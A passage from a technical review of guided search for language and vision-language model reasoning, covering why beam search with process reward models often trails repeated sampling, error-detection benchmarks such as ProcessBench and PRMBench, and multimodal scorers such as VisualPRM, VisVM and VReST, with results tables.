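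It is less clear why Liu and colleagues found an advantage for search with the Qwen team's PRMs while Cinquin and colleagues, using one of the same PRMs, found none. Cinquin and colleagues used a policy that was better at mathematics, and their beam search sampled 24 steps per level, while Liu and colleagues went up to 256. The larger budget doesn't fully explain the difference, because Snell and colleagues found that beam search lost its advantage as the budget grew. A more accurate PRM might tolerate more candidates, as the theory predicts, but testing this takes a lot of compute. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, even a beam of width four took about a week on one GPU for each subject and random seed.

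Difficulty also does not explain why best-of-N was the best method for Liu and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter policy at every difficulty level. They classed a problem as hard if the policy itself solved it less than 10% of the time, and smaller policies gained most from beam search on such problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models reason well enough without step-by-step selection, but that can hardly apply to problems the models nearly always get wrong. A stronger policy's mistakes may be harder for a PRM to detect. The result could also be partly due to chance, since the policy's success rate was 80% or lower on at most 119 of the 500 problems, and only some of those were hard.

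## Diagnostic studies of why guided searches fail

A guided search can fail because the policy never generates a step that could lead to the right answer, or because it generates one and the search discards it. A better policy would help in the first case, and a better scorer or a less strict selection rule would help in the second. Final accuracy doesn't show which occurred, so Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined failed beam searches to find out.

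### Where search falls behind repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH, as policies. They tested two scorers: a value model, which learns from final answers to predict whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data. The beam search sampled eight next steps from every prefix it kept. They compared its finished solutions with the same number of independent samples by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

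With a single solution, search was far ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-guided search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows search's lead in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH. For the last two rows, the training data contained no problems of the level tested.

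| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

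At 32 solutions, the value model's deficit increases with each level and is larger on unfamiliar problems. The PRM's deficit is larger but less regular, and on level 5 it is barely larger for unfamiliar problems than for familiar ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data hurt the PRM's performance.

Comparing search with independent sampling at the same number of finished solutions favors search, because search samples about eight times as many steps. Part of its lead at smaller numbers of solutions therefore comes from extra compute. At 32 solutions, search did worse than independent sampling, even though it generated about as much text as 256 independent solutions.

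Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one sampled solution is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Among 32 independent samples, at least one is almost certainly right, but a majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer. Suppose instead that a search ends with 32 correct solutions 80% of the time and 32 wrong ones otherwise. Its coverage and its majority-vote accuracy are then both 80%. Search's lower coverage at 32 solutions therefore doesn't show that the answers chosen from them would be worse. Coverage matters directly where a program can recognize a correct solution, as in theorem proving. With only one solution, coverage equals accuracy, so search's early lead is also a lead in accuracy.

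### Failing to generate and failing to keep

To find out why value-guided searches fail, Yu and colleagues examined searches that sampled 64 candidates per step and kept 8. They ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any rollout reached the correct answer. They counted a generation failure when a step produced no valid candidates, and a selection failure when it produced at least one but the search kept none of them.

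Selection failures made up from 77% of the total for Mistral on MATH to 89% for DeepSeekMath on GSM8K. On unfamiliar problems, the shares were 84% for level 4 and 81% for level 5. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat this analysis for the PRM.

The share of failures that are generation failures, in which the policy proposes no valid step, depends on how many candidates it generates. If 5% of its steps are valid, a set of 64 candidates includes a valid one 96% of the time, compared with 34% for a set of eight. A search with fewer candidates would therefore have more generation failures.

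Rollout labels can mislead a PRM during training, and they can also inflate the share of failures attributed to selection. Suppose all 64 candidates on a MATH problem are equally bad, and each rollout has a 0.1% chance of reaching the right answer by luck. With 1,024 rollouts in total, at least one candidate will look valid 64% of the time. About 52% of the time, a candidate outside the kept eight will look valid and none of the kept ones will. In those cases, the method would record a selection failure even though the scorer had no better candidate to choose.

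A separate test of the first step supports the main finding. As the number of candidates rose to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the scorers kept a valid one slightly more often at best, and sometimes less often. This fits the theory that a larger pool gives wrong candidates more chances to score high. Keeping up to 16 prefixes reduced the gap between how often a valid candidate existed and how often one was kept, but did not eliminate it.

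Selection also failed most often when few candidates were valid. Some of this effect is unavoidable. A random choice of eight from 64 candidates misses every valid one 76% of the time if two are valid, and 9% of the time if 16 are.

### Relying less on the scorer

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first draws prefixes at random in proportion to *e*^(score/*T*), much as particle filtering does. The second completes each candidate with one rollout, has the same value model score the finished text, and combines the two scores:

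λ × (score of the finished solution) + (1 − λ) × (score of the prefix)

The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the search kept at least one valid prefix.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, *T* = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, *T* = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, *T* = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
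| One rollout, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One rollout, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, as the training labels do, the best prefix at *T* = 10 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. So choosing almost at random kept a valid prefix more often than following the value model's ranking did. The top-ranked candidates were probably similar and shared mistakes.

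The measure also favors variety, because keeping eight valid prefixes scores no higher than keeping one. Choosing at random at every step would amount to repeated sampling with most of the text discarded. The gains are for individual selection rounds, so they don't show how much either remedy would improve a complete search. The rollouts also require 64 extra completions per step.

*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up that did run complete searches, gave the value model ten slightly different final layers. Their scores tend to be similar for prefixes like those in the training data and to differ for unfamiliar ones. For each place in the beam, the search draws a random mixture of the ten layers and keeps the candidate that this mixture ranks first, so a prefix with an uncertain score has some chance of surviving. The table shows coverage on GSM8K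 with Mistral 7B.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Value-guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The new search matched repeated sampling at 16 solutions but again sampled eight times as many steps. It also lost 7.6 points with a single solution, where coverage equals accuracy. Adding a bonus for uncertainty to each score did worse than the ordinary value model, so the random draws seem to matter. Yu and colleagues say the method helps little on MATH, where the value model is poor, and that a scorer can be confident but wrong.

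In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) also find that PRMs score unfamiliar reasoning unreliably. They estimate a PRM's uncertainty by scoring a step several times with random parts of the network switched off, and train a controller to divide the compute based on that estimate.

### What the scorers respond to

If scorers discard good steps, knowing which parts of a step they use may help explain why. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) split each step into a plan in words and the mathematical expressions that carry it out. They told one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write the plan without any calculations and had another copy do the calculations. For the rectangle problem, the plan might be "Use the perimeter to find the width" and the calculation "6*w* = 36, so *w* = 6".

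Researchers ran MCTS on the training problems and collected pairs of steps whose values differed by more than 0.7. They used these pairs to train reward models that read different parts of the text, starting from either DeepSeekMath-7B or Qwen2-7B. Each reward model then guided a greedy search with five candidates per step.

| What the scorer reads | GSM8K, DeepSeekMath | MATH, DeepSeekMath | GSM8K, Qwen2 | MATH, Qwen2 |
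|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one solution | 78.5% | 31.2% | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| Plans and expressions | 86.2% | 38.6% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| Expressions only | 85.8% | 39.6% | 83.8% | 35.1% |
| Latest expression only | 82.1% | 37.5% | 81.7% | 33.1% |
| Everything so far and the next plan | 79.4% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 31.4% |

Removing the words made no significant difference in any of the four settings. Removing the earlier expressions lowered accuracy, so the scorers must use some information about how a calculation follows from the previous ones. But with DeepSeekMath, the latest expression alone gave about three-quarters of the gain on MATH.

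The scorers in the last row had to judge a plan before the policy carried it out, and on MATH they barely helped. Ma and colleagues conclude that scorers have trouble judging logic expressed in words. But this task is also harder because two candidates with the same plan can have different values. One may contain a calculation error, which no scorer could predict from the plan. The instructions also kept calculations out of the plans, so the expressions held most of what a scorer could check. The result may not apply to proofs, where the argument is largely in the words.

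A scorer that can't evaluate plans will miss a bad choice of method until it shows in the calculations. This could partly explain why Cinquin and colleagues found a weak link between early scores and final answers. Ma and colleagues also observed that their searches favored shorter solutions.

The scorer given only expressions also improved a much larger policy, raising Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 48.5% to 54.1% on MATH, although the scorer's training data came from the 8-billion-parameter model. Expressions may vary less between policies than wording does, but Ma and colleagues report no comparison with the full-text scorer on the larger model.

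### Whether error-detection tests predict useful scorers

Running a full search with every candidate scorer takes a lot of compute, so researchers often test scorers on written solutions instead. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step, and three had to agree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of five annotators agreed.

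Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K problems, compared with 51.8% on olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems. Outcome labels are therefore much less reliable for judging steps on hard problems. The test stops at the first error because the correctness of later steps becomes debatable, so it doesn't measure whether a scorer recognizes when a later step corrects the error.

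The average F1 score was 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Small scorers have since improved. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before judging and scores 80.5 with a vote over eight judgments.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test whether PRMs detect particular kinds of error. They had GPT-4o insert mistakes such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular reasoning into correct solutions from PRM800K, which produced 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. People scored 83.8, the best models 68.8 and random guessing 50. Some PRMs approved most steps, whether right or wrong. For example, ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

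PRMs did especially badly on redundant and circular steps, averaging 51.7. A search guided by such a PRM could easily fill up with steps that add nothing, like the repetitive solutions in the searches by Snell and colleagues. However, the mistakes GPT-4o inserted may differ from those a policy makes during a search. PRMs trained on PRM800K may also have an advantage on PRMBench, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes them from its comparison.

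Song and colleagues found almost no relation between seven PRMs' scores on PRMBench and their best-of-8 accuracy. Somers' D, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.05. But the accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so the PRMs' ranking by accuracy could be mostly noise.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, using six PRMs in best-of-8, MCTS and a beam search of width four on MATH-500, with one Mistral and one Qwen policy.

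| PRM | ProcessBench, MATH problems | Mistral, best-of-8 | Mistral, beam | Qwen, best-of-8 | Qwen, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 23.4 | 40.0% | 41.2% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| RLHFlow 8B | 36.5 | 42.4% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 79.8% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 45.9 | 48.0% | 51.0% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 47.2 | 49.6% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen, PRM800K labels | 66.5 | 44.2% | 47.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
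| Qwen team's 7B PRM | 77.1 | 48.0% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 81.2% |

The PRMs that were worst at detecting errors were generally also the worst guides, but the best guide was not the PRM that detected errors best. Skywork's 7B model ranked first in four of the six combinations of policy and method, despite its middling error-detection score on ProcessBench. The rank correlation between ProcessBench score and beam-search accuracy was 0.54 for Mistral and 0.83 for Qwen. Neither is statistically significant, because with only six PRMs the correlation would have to be about 0.89.

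The Math-Shepherd PRM was the worst guide for the Mistral policy, although both come from the same project. The policy had been trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from a Math-Shepherd PRM, so its remaining mistakes may be the ones such a PRM fails to detect.

Changing one part of a scorer at a time gives clearer evidence. When Gan and colleagues removed the step labels from their training data, error detection suffered much more than beam search. In *GPRM* (2026), by contrast, error detection and search both improved when the scorer could use the steps after the one it was judging. Its average score on ProcessBench and PRMBench rose from 61.6 to 72.6, its best-of-8 accuracy from 47.8% to 50.0%, and its accuracy in greedy search from 48.6% to 55.0%. The search gain required 72% more tokens, and some of it may come from looking ahead rather than from better error detection.

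Scorers with similar best-of-8 results can also perform differently in search. The 4-billion-parameter *GPRM* scorer and R-PRM, an earlier 7-billion-parameter one, reached 50.1% and 49.6% in best-of-8, but 55.0% and 49.4% in greedy search. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend testing a scorer inside the search algorithm that will use it. Few benchmarks do this, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists one, MPBench, which covers problems with images and tests both guided search and step correctness.

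## Experiments with vision-language models

When a problem includes an image, a solution can also fail because the policy misreads the image. Suppose the rectangle problem comes as a drawing with sides marked *w* and 2*w* and the perimeter marked 36, and the policy reads the 36 as 30. It writes 6*w* = 30, then *w* = 5, then an area of 50. Each step follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong because the first equation doesn't match the drawing. This is a perception error, whereas getting *w* = 9 from 6*w* = 36 would be a reasoning error.

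Perception errors could make guided search either more or less useful than it is on text. They tend to come early, so a scorer that catches one can save the compute needed for the rest of the solution. But PRMs seem to be least reliable at early steps, and the mistake can't be detected from the text alone. If a label is hard to read, the policy may also misread it in most of its samples, and a wider search then produces more copies of the same error. The policy is unlikely to correct the error later, since models in Ding and Zhang's altered-step test rarely corrected a false reading even though they still had the image.

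### Training scorers to check the picture

*VisualPRM* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter PRM for images. Its training labels come from rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd, and a step counts as correct if the success rate of the rollouts from it is above a threshold. In best-of-N, the PRM raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-78B, a large open model, by an average of 5.9 points over seven benchmarks and did better than an ORM or majority voting. The project also released VisualProcessBench, a test with 26,950 hand-marked steps.

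Rollout labels have an extra weakness here because many questions about images are multiple-choice, and a policy that has misread the picture can still guess the right option. If each of 16 rollouts guesses at random among eight options, at least one is right 88% of the time, so most misreadings would be labeled correct with a threshold of zero.

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model as a judge and labeled perception separately from reasoning. GPT-4.1 wrote each solution in two parts, first describing the image step by step and then reasoning about it. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked the steps in order and stopped at the first error. Ong and colleagues also ran 16 rollouts from every step and discarded solutions that o4-mini approved but that failed the rollout check.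 The resulting dataset has about 290,000 solutions with 1.32 million steps, 17% of them wrong.

Perception errors make up 86% of the wrong steps, which probably overstates how often perception is the only problem. The description comes first and o4-mini stops at the first error, so a solution with both kinds of error counts only as a perception error. Two-thirds of the solutions also come from one source, RAVEN, whose puzzles ask for the missing tile in a grid of shapes. o4-mini found an error in more than 99% of the RAVEN solutions, and it may have misread some of the puzzles itself. But perception errors were also the majority in each of the other five sources, from 59% for everyday photographs to 96% for simple arithmetic with pictures of objects.

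PRMs trained on the judge's labels were better than those trained on rollout labels at rollout thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The two kinds of label agreed on only about 20% of the incorrect samples.

To test perception directly, Ong and colleagues took 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzles and had GPT-4.1 make one small change to each, such as a wrong color or number. Their PRMs, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, achieved F1 scores of 66.8 and 70.3 at telling the correct descriptions from the altered ones. Before training, the same models scored 46.8 and 56.3. PRMs trained without perception labels scored 33.3, the score a model would get by approving every description.

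Perception labels also improved final answers. Without them, average accuracy on four test sets fell by 2.3 to 3.1 points for policies with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and by 0.5 to 1.6 points for those with 27 and 32 billion. Ong and colleagues suggest that the larger policies misread images less often. Leaving out perception errors also removes most of the training examples of mistakes, which could explain part of the drop.

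*VRPRM* (2025) describes a vision-language reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging a step. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one that specializes in perception and can cut off a faulty solution so that the policy regenerates the rest.

### Choosing steps or scoring finished solutions

Ong and colleagues used their PRMs in three ways. Greedy selection samples N candidates for each next step and keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Whole-solution scoring samples N complete solutions, and the PRM scores each as if it were a single step. Step averaging also samples N complete solutions but ranks them by their mean step score. With the same N, all three generate roughly the same amount of text.

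The test sets were MMMU, MathVista, MathVision, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA. PuzzleVQA's puzzles require finding the rule behind an abstract pattern, and AlgoPuzzleVQA's require an algorithm. The table shows accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter PRM on the four sets for which Ong and colleagues compared all the methods.

| Policy | Method | AlgoPuzzleVQA | MMMU | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | Average |
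|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One solution | 29.9% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| | Greedy selection | 28.0% | 56.6% | 71.2% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| | Whole-solution scoring | 35.3% | 57.4% | 71.0% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| | Majority vote | 31.4% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | One solution | 29.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| | Greedy selection | 38.2% | 54.7% | 61.2% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
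| | Whole-solution scoring | 41.1% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 59.0% | 55.9% |
| | Majority vote | 37.1% | 55.7% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 53.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | One solution | 29.9% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| | Greedy selection | 40.0% | 62.3% | 64.7% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| | Whole-solution scoring | 41.1% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 59.6% |
| | Majority vote | 42.0% | 63.1% | 63.8% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

Whole-solution scoring had a higher average than greedy selection for every policy. With the 3-billion-parameter PRM, the averages were 54.2% against 51.3% for Qwen, 54.5% against 51.9% for Gemma3-12B, and 59.7% against 56.9% for Gemma3-27B. Across both PRMs, three policies and four test sets, greedy selection scored higher in 3 of 24 comparisons. Most of the leads in the averages are close to three points over 3,800 questions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smallest, 0.8 points, could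 be.

Greedy selection also had a lower average than majority voting, which needs no scorer, in all six cases. With Qwen on AlgoPuzzleVQA, greedy selection did worse than a single solution. Ong and colleagues write that it was consistently the worst way to use the PRM, but step averaging had a lower average in two of the six cases.

On MathVision, the fifth set, they report results only for whole-solution scoring. Scoring with the 7-billion-parameter PRM raised accuracy from 24.2% to 26.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 28.1% to 33.9% for Gemma3-12B, and from 32.4% to 40.9% for Gemma3-27B.

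Oddly, a PRM trained on single steps works best on entire solutions. Ong and colleagues think the full context helps it judge. A description of a pattern may look plausible until later steps show that no answer fits it, and by then greedy selection can no longer discard it.

They also tested VisualPRM on the same policies. It helped less than their own PRMs, raising Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average over the five sets by 5.0 to 6.2 points, compared with 8.2 to 8.9 for theirs. On MathVista, it lowered accuracy in six of eight tests. VisualPRM was trained on solutions from an InternVL model, so Qwen's and Gemma's writing styles may have been unlike its training data. With VisualPRM, scoring whole solutions and averaging step scores gave similar results, so the advantage of whole-solution scoring may depend on the PRM.

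### A beam that narrows

A search that keeps several prefixes might do better than greedy selection. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, tested a beam that starts wide and narrows as the solution gets longer. In a trial on 5,000 questions, they had found that the candidates' chances of success varied most at the early steps, and that the PRM had the most trouble predicting them there. The early choices therefore matter most and are the hardest to get right. The number of prefixes at step *t* is

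*b*ₜ = max(12 − *t*, 2)

and each step is a fixed block of 30 tokens. Each prefix normally gets only one continuation. The search therefore starts 12 solutions and drops the lowest-scoring one after each block until two are left. Since it doesn't branch after the first block, it resembles best-of-12 with early elimination more than an ordinary beam search. A solution of ten blocks requires 12 + 11 + … + 3 = 75 blocks, or 7.5 times as much text as a single solution. Hu and colleagues measured 7.2 to 8.7 times.

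The PRM learns success rates from rollouts on about 300,000 questions. Hu and colleagues left out most multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses would spoil the labels. They also added a ranking loss. For two steps from the same prefix whose success rates differ by more than 0.3, it is

−ln σ(*r̂*₁ − *r̂*₂)

where *r̂*₁ is the PRM's score for the better step, *r̂*₂ is its score for the worse one, and σ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the PRM puts more distance between them. This matches the choices in greedy selection better than those in the narrowing beam, which mostly compares prefixes from different solutions.

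With this search, Qwen2-VL-7B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 51.2% to 59.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 59.6% to 64.2%. The baseline generates only one solution, so these gains include the benefit of using seven or eight times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues also compared methods at similar compute on MathVista, MathVision, ChartQA (chart questions), and M3CoT (multi-step questions). The table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's average accuracy with four versions of the scorer.

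| Scorer's training | Best-of-8 | Greedy, 8 next steps | Narrowing beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 59.8% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Hard labels for steps | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| Soft labels, no ranking loss | 60.8% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Soft labels and ranking loss | 61.5% | 61.2% | 62.4% |

A single solution averages 53.8% on these four sets. Best-of-8 with the full scorer adds 7.6 points, and replacing best-of-8 with the narrowing beam adds only 0.9 more. The beam search also depends more on good step labels than best-of-8 does, and it did worse than best-of-8 when the scorer was trained only on final answers.

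Hu and colleagues report that the narrowing beam consistently beat best-of-N on MathVista as the budget grew, but that test excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. On all 1,000 questions, the two methods nearly tied, at 67.2% and 67.4%. The scorer also worked best with policies that had helped generate its training data. For InternVL2-8B, which had not, the search improved accuracy by only 3.0 points over a single solution.

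### Retrieved knowledge at each step

Policies can also fail because they lack knowledge. *Progressive Multimodal Reasoning via Active Retrieval* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes AR-MCTS, which retrieves material each time it expands a node. Its sources include 34,500 mathematics problems with worked solutions, a large question bank and Wikipedia. The search gives different retrieved passages to different candidates for the next step, except for one candidate that receives none. In a sample of MathVista solutions, those from AR-MCTS formed 46 clusters by meaning, compared with 38 for ordinary step sampling.

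AR-MCTS uses the full tree search mainly to label steps for training the PRM. When answering a question, it keeps only the top-scoring step in each round and finishes by the fourth round, so it behaves much like greedy selection with retrieval. The table shows accuracy on MathVista.

| Policy | One solution | Majority vote | ORM picks a solution | AR-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
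| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 64.2% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.3% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 64.1% |

AR-MCTS scored 0.3 to 1.8 points higher than the better of the two sampling methods. The gains were larger on three-step problems from another set, We-Math, where Qwen2-VL-7B solved 40.6% with AR-MCTS and 34.6% with the ORM. But LLaVA-OneVision-72B did worse on these problems with AR-MCTS (38.9%) than with one solution (40.6%) or the ORM (44.2%).

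Most of AR-MCTS's advantage seems to come from retrieval. Without it, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista fell to 61.9%, slightly below its accuracy when the ORM chose among finished solutions. Dong and colleagues also compared the methods with equal numbers of candidate solutions, up to 32, and found that AR-MCTS's lead grew as the number increased. This comparison did not equalize compute, because retrieval takes time and makes every prompt longer.

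Some of the retrieved problems come from the same benchmarks that Dong and colleagues used for testing. They removed overlapping questions by matching text patterns, which can miss a reworded question or one that reuses the same figure.

### A model that scores its own steps

*VReST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning steps without a trained reward model. Each step consists of a sub-question and its answer. The policy is prompted with two yes-or-no questions, first whether the sub-questions so far are useful and then whether the latest answer is correct. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the respective probabilities of a "Yes", the step's reward is their geometric mean, √(*R*₁*R*₂). A step with *R*₁ = 0.9 and *R*₂ = 0.1 gets 0.30, well below the arithmetic mean of 0.50.

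MCTS uses these rewards over ten iterations. In each iteration, it samples five candidates for each step, keeps the best and continues until it reaches an answer or a depth of eight. Ten iterations can therefore generate as much text as about 50 complete solutions. The system returns the path with the highest average reward or takes a majority vote over ten paths. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B, including those on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. The last column gives the average time per MathVista question.

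| Method | MathVista | MathVision, 304 problems | CharXiv | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 54.6% | 14.5% | 27.3% | 7 s |
| Majority vote over 10 | 62.3% | 21.7% | 30.9% | 15 s |
| Best-of-10, scored by the policy | 57.7% | 19.1% | 31.8% | 19 s |
| VReST, best path | 64.5% | 26.6% | 33.1% | 109 s |
| VReST, vote over paths | 65.4% | 28.3% | 38.1% | 109 s |

VReST's search with a vote beat ordinary majority voting by 3.1 points on MathVista and by larger margins on the other two sets. On MathVision, it solved 86 problems instead of 66. But it took about seven times as long. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of samples or iterations, but a VReST iteration generates several times as much text as a sample. A fair comparison would give majority voting about 50 samples or seven times as much time.

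The policy's scores were also poor at picking a finished solution. On MathVista, best-of-10 with these scores was much less accurate than majority voting. The search may do better because it averages many scores along each path, while best-of-10 used only the final step's score. Ong and colleagues had less success with self-scoring. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged its own steps in greedy selection, accuracy was lower than with a single solution on all four test sets.

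### Scoring by the weakest quality

A single score can hide a perception error if the reasoning that follows is clear and logical. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, therefore give each step several scores, for qualities such as agreement with the image and logical consistency. Their method, MMS-PRM, uses a prompted model with 32 billion parameters to choose the qualities that matter for a step and rate each one. The search then combines the ratings with

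*g*(*v*) = −max over *j* of (*z*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ) − ρ Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ)

Here *v*ⱼ is the step's rating from 0 to 1 for quality *j*, *z*ⱼ is the target for that quality, and ρ is 0.1. The first term depends only on the quality furthest from its target. The second is a small penalty for the total shortfall, which separates steps whose largest shortfalls are equal.

Suppose one step scores 0.2 for agreement with the image and 0.9 for each of two other qualities, while a second step scores 0.6 for all three. The first step has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.60. With every target set to 1, however, the first step's combined score is −0.8 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.90 and the second's is −0.4 − 0.1 × 1.2 = −0.52, so the search ranks the second step higher because it has no serious flaw.

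As with Mulberry, this search produces training data. Lv and colleagues pair better and worse paths from MCTS and train InternVL2.5-MPO, an 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer the better ones. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 69.4% to 71.0% with ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and to 73.0% with the full method. On MathVista, the corresponding figures were 65.0%, 65.9% and 67.5%. The extra computation comes during training, which took 9 hours of fine-tuning and 18 hours of preference training, on top of the search, where the 32-billion-parameter model rated every step.

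These figures compare trained models, so they don't show whether the search would beat best-of-N with the same compute. On M3CoT, the full method reached 79.7%, compared with 71.2% for preference training without MCTS and 75.3% for a search that used a weighted sum of the ratings. The gain over the weighted sum supports focusing on the weakest quality. But the fine-tuned baseline scored 67.4% in this set of tests and 75.7% in the main results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

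### Describing an image

An image has no single correct description, but a scorer can compare each sentence with the picture as soon as the policy writes it. Wang, Yang and colleagues use this in VisVM, a value model that guides the policy as it writes descriptions one sentence at a time (*Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*).

The reward for a sentence comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A sentence can match well and still lead the policy to invent details in the next one, so VisVM learns to predict future rewards too. Its training pushes the value *V* of sentence *i* toward

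*r*ᵢ + γ*V*(sentence *i* + 1)

where *r*ᵢ is the CLIP reward and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The search samples six candidates for every sentence and keeps the one with the highest value.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods with LLaVA-Next-7B on 500 photographs. The table shows the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the photograph, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the photograph, and how much of the photograph's content the descriptions cover.

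| Method | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented objects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description, no search | 32.4% | 5.9% | 63.9% |
| Best-of-30, chosen by GPT-4o | 27.1% | 5.2% | 65.3% |
| Greedy search with CLIP | 28.4% | 5.5% | 66.1% |
| MCTS with CLIP | 25.9% | 4.7% | 67.3% |
| Greedy search with VisVM | 26.2% | 4.6% | 66.8% |

With VisVM, descriptions included fewer invented objects and were no less complete. In a blind comparison of 200 pairs, people preferred VisVM's descriptions to those from best-of-30 by 60.2% to 30.2%. Preferences were more evenly divided between VisVM and MCTS, at 44.9% to 39.9%, but MCTS used about seven times as much compute.

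VisVM's greedy search also took less compute than best-of-30, since it generated about a fifth as much text. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of step-by-step search beating a choice among finished outputs with less compute. But the two methods also used different scorers, since GPT-4o chose among the finished descriptions while VisVM chose the individual sentences. Wang and colleagues don't report best-of-N with VisVM or CLIP as the judge, so some of the advantage may come from a better scorer rather than from search.

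The effect of looking ahead is easier to isolate because CLIP and VisVM guided the same greedy search. VisVM did as well with eight candidates per sentence as CLIP did with 16. When each was used to choose only one sentence and the policy wrote the rest without guidance, 31.6% of descriptions contained an invented object with CLIP and 30.9% with VisVM. The difference is only three or four descriptions, so most of VisVM's benefit must come from repeated choices.

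### Whether images change the comparison

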